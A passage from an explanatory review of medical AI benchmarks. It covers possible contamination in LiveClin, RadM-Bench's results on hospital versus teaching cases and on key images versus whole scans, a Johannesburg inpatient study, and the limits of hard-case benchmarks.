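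With 200 cases per period, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The 45.0% also appears to be GPT-5's best result from the earlier periods, which makes the drop look bigger. Physicians checked the questions in the main benchmark but not those in the pilot.

Scores could also drop for reasons other than memorisation. The questions cover treatment as well as diagnosis, so some answers may depend on a drug newer than the model's training data, and Wang and colleagues count such outdated knowledge as part of the effect. The newer cases may also be harder. Comparing models with different training cutoffs would help test this, because harder cases should lower every model's score on the same cases, whereas memorisation should make each model's score fall at its own cutoff.

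Scores didn't drop notably on MedReaMM's 2025 cases, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5's result, because MedReaMM has only 625 cases from all years. If 50 of them were from 2025, the margin of error for that year would be about 14 points, so a 10-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

On the full LiveClin benchmark, the best model answered every question correctly in 35.7% of cases. Accuracy on individual questions can be much higher than this. The average case has 4.69 questions, so a model that answered each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 35% of cases entirely right. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better than attending physicians and worse than the more senior chief physicians.

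Wang and colleagues plan to replace all the cases every January and July, at an estimated cost of $53,500 each time. Regular replacement is needed because a case from early 2025 may be in the training data of a model released in late 2026.

The paper also reports scores for nine models on cases from July and August 2025 as evidence that the results are stable. Every model scored 1.3 or 1.4 points above its early-2025 result in July and 1.2 to 1.4 points below it in August. Models whose accuracy ranges from 9% to 36% would not normally change by such similar amounts, so these figures need an explanation before they can count as evidence of stability.

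### Key images and whole scans

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, RadM-Bench, compares its 360 hospital cases with 360 teaching cases from Eurorad. Both sets have 40 cases from each of nine areas of radiology. Ten models listed five diagnoses per case in order of likelihood, and two radiologists marked the lists without knowing which model had written each one.

Each diagnosis can earn up to three points. For a patient with hereditary angioedema of the small bowel, "angioedema" earns one point, adding either the site or the cause earns two in total, and a complete diagnosis earns three. The points are then multiplied according to the diagnosis's place on the list, by 1.0 for first, 0.8 for second, and down to 0.2 for fifth, so a complete diagnosis in third place earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The final score is the highest result on the list.

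For the hospital cases, the models received the history alone, the history with the key images, or the history with the scans as video. The video contained either every frame or one frame in five. The table shows the average scores of the four proprietary models.

| Material | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases, history only | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
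| Teaching cases, key images | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Hospital cases, history only | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Hospital cases, key images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Hospital cases, one frame in five | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hospital cases, every frame | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On the hospital cases, o3's score with key images fell from 1.14 to 0.79, but GPT-4o's fell by only 0.04 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's did not fall. Wu and colleagues write that the proprietary models did substantially worse on these cases, which is true of o3 but not of the other two.

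The researchers suggest that the models may have seen the Eurorad teaching cases in training, though they didn't test for it. If the models had memorised the text of those cases, they should have scored higher on them than on the hospital cases when given only the history. All four scored lower. The hospital histories were about twice as long, which may have hidden some effect of memory, but o3's drop from the teaching cases to the hospital cases clearly comes from the images, which added 0.66 to its score on the teaching cases and 0.20 on the hospital cases. The teaching cases had a median of six images, against two for the hospital cases, and their images were probably chosen as clearer examples. o3 may also have recognised some of them.

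The differences between models nearly disappeared on the hospital cases. With key images, o3 led the open model InternVL3-78B by 0.66 on the teaching cases but by 0.04 on the hospital cases. Its lead over GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, shrank from 0.33 to 0.02. The four proprietary models still scored higher than the two largest Chinese open models, InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but the margins of error are about 0.1 either way.

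The hospital histories were in Chinese, but that doesn't seem to have held the models back. When Wu and colleagues translated the histories into English and ran the models again, all ten scored lower, with o3 falling from 0.59 to 0.40. A loss of about a third is surprisingly large for translated histories of about 76 words, so the translation may have dropped important details.

All eight models that could process every frame scored 5% to 31% lower with whole scans than with key images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did no better with whole scans than with the history alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can't pick out the slices that matter. This fits the results, because whoever chose the key images had already picked out those slices.

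The video format may have lowered the models' scores. A radiologist scrolls back and forth and adjusts the contrast, whereas the models got compressed video with fixed settings and less detail than the original scan. The same models might do better with proper viewing tools, and newer models may handle long scans better. Still, MEDSYN and MedThinkVQA use images that somebody has already selected, so a high score on either isn't evidence that a model can find the abnormality in a full scan.

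### Records from a working hospital

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. They collected 539 records with clinical notes, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 of these patients. Three AI models, calibrated against the specialists' marking, then scored the ten models' diagnoses and those the ward doctors had recorded at the time.

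All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors for diagnosis and treatment safety. GPT-5.1 scored highest, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 and a preview of Gemini 3. The models' scores varied by less than 15%, although the most expensive cost 50 times as much per case as the cheapest.

The comparison with the ward doctors isn't entirely fair. The doctors were treating patients under pressure and often left their reasoning out of the notes, while the models received a record that researchers had assembled after the patient went home. The team also chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the doctors disagreed most about them, though they report that the results also held in the other 139. The three judges came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made most of the tested models.

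These patients weren't a random sample of ward patients either. Every record had to include laboratory results and at least one other kind of test. The team excluded simple cases and those without an essential test, such as a suspected stroke with no brain scan. Doctors at a crowded hospital may have to manage such a patient without the scan.

The models also received the radiologists' reports. Adding these to the images raised scores by about 6%, far less than expert summaries did in MedThinkVQA. The two studies score answers differently, though, and the ward's notes may already have mentioned what the scans showed.

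The Claude models accepted no more than 100 images per case, and the largest record had over 1,200, so they answered only about 65% of cases. The Gemini models answered 99% to 100%. Bassett and colleagues treated unanswered cases as missing data, so Claude's averages largely leave out the patients with the most images. This problem would not have come up in a benchmark with eight images per case.

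Some tests on hospital records involve predicting outcomes rather than making a diagnosis. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a test in which models use data from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital and how long the stay will be. These outcomes are easy to check, but a model could predict them well without identifying the patient's disease.

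RadM-Bench and the Johannesburg study suggest that benchmark rank is a poor guide to choosing among the leading models. In RadM-Bench, models whose scores differed widely on teaching cases scored similarly on hospital cases, and scores in the Johannesburg study were also close. Neither study provides much evidence on whether benchmarks can identify models that are too weak to use at all.

Both studies also used records of patients who had already left hospital. A prospective study would give the model each record as it stood on the first day, then track whether the doctors changed their minds and whether their patients did better. A more accurate first diagnosis doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the Dutch trial of early blood tests, doctors were right more often on the first day but took just as long to reach a final diagnosis.

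### The case for hard cases

Wei and colleagues chose difficult cases to test models on the patients for whom doctors would normally consult specialists in several fields. They see carefully prepared reports as a first step before messier hospital data. If a model can't reach the diagnosis without irrelevant material in the report, it is unlikely to do better with it. They also argue that a list of five or ten diagnoses suits the way a doctor would use such a system, as a source of ideas in a puzzling case.

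Published cases also tend to have more reliable answers, because a case report often includes a biopsy, an operation or months of follow-up that settles the question. In Johannesburg, however, the most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the first pair of specialists disagreed most, and Bassett and colleagues report that these reviews favoured the models' combined diagnoses over the specialists'. If so, some of the original answers were probably wrong, and a model would have lost marks for giving the correct diagnosis.

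Hard cases are well suited to finding out where models fail, but a benchmark made only of them can't measure false alarms. MedReaMM contains no patients whose symptoms turn out to be harmless, so a model that suggests a rare disease for everyone loses few points. In an ordinary clinic, those suggestions would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. Adding ordinary patients with the same symptoms, and counting how often each model ranks a rare disease first, would show how serious the problem is.
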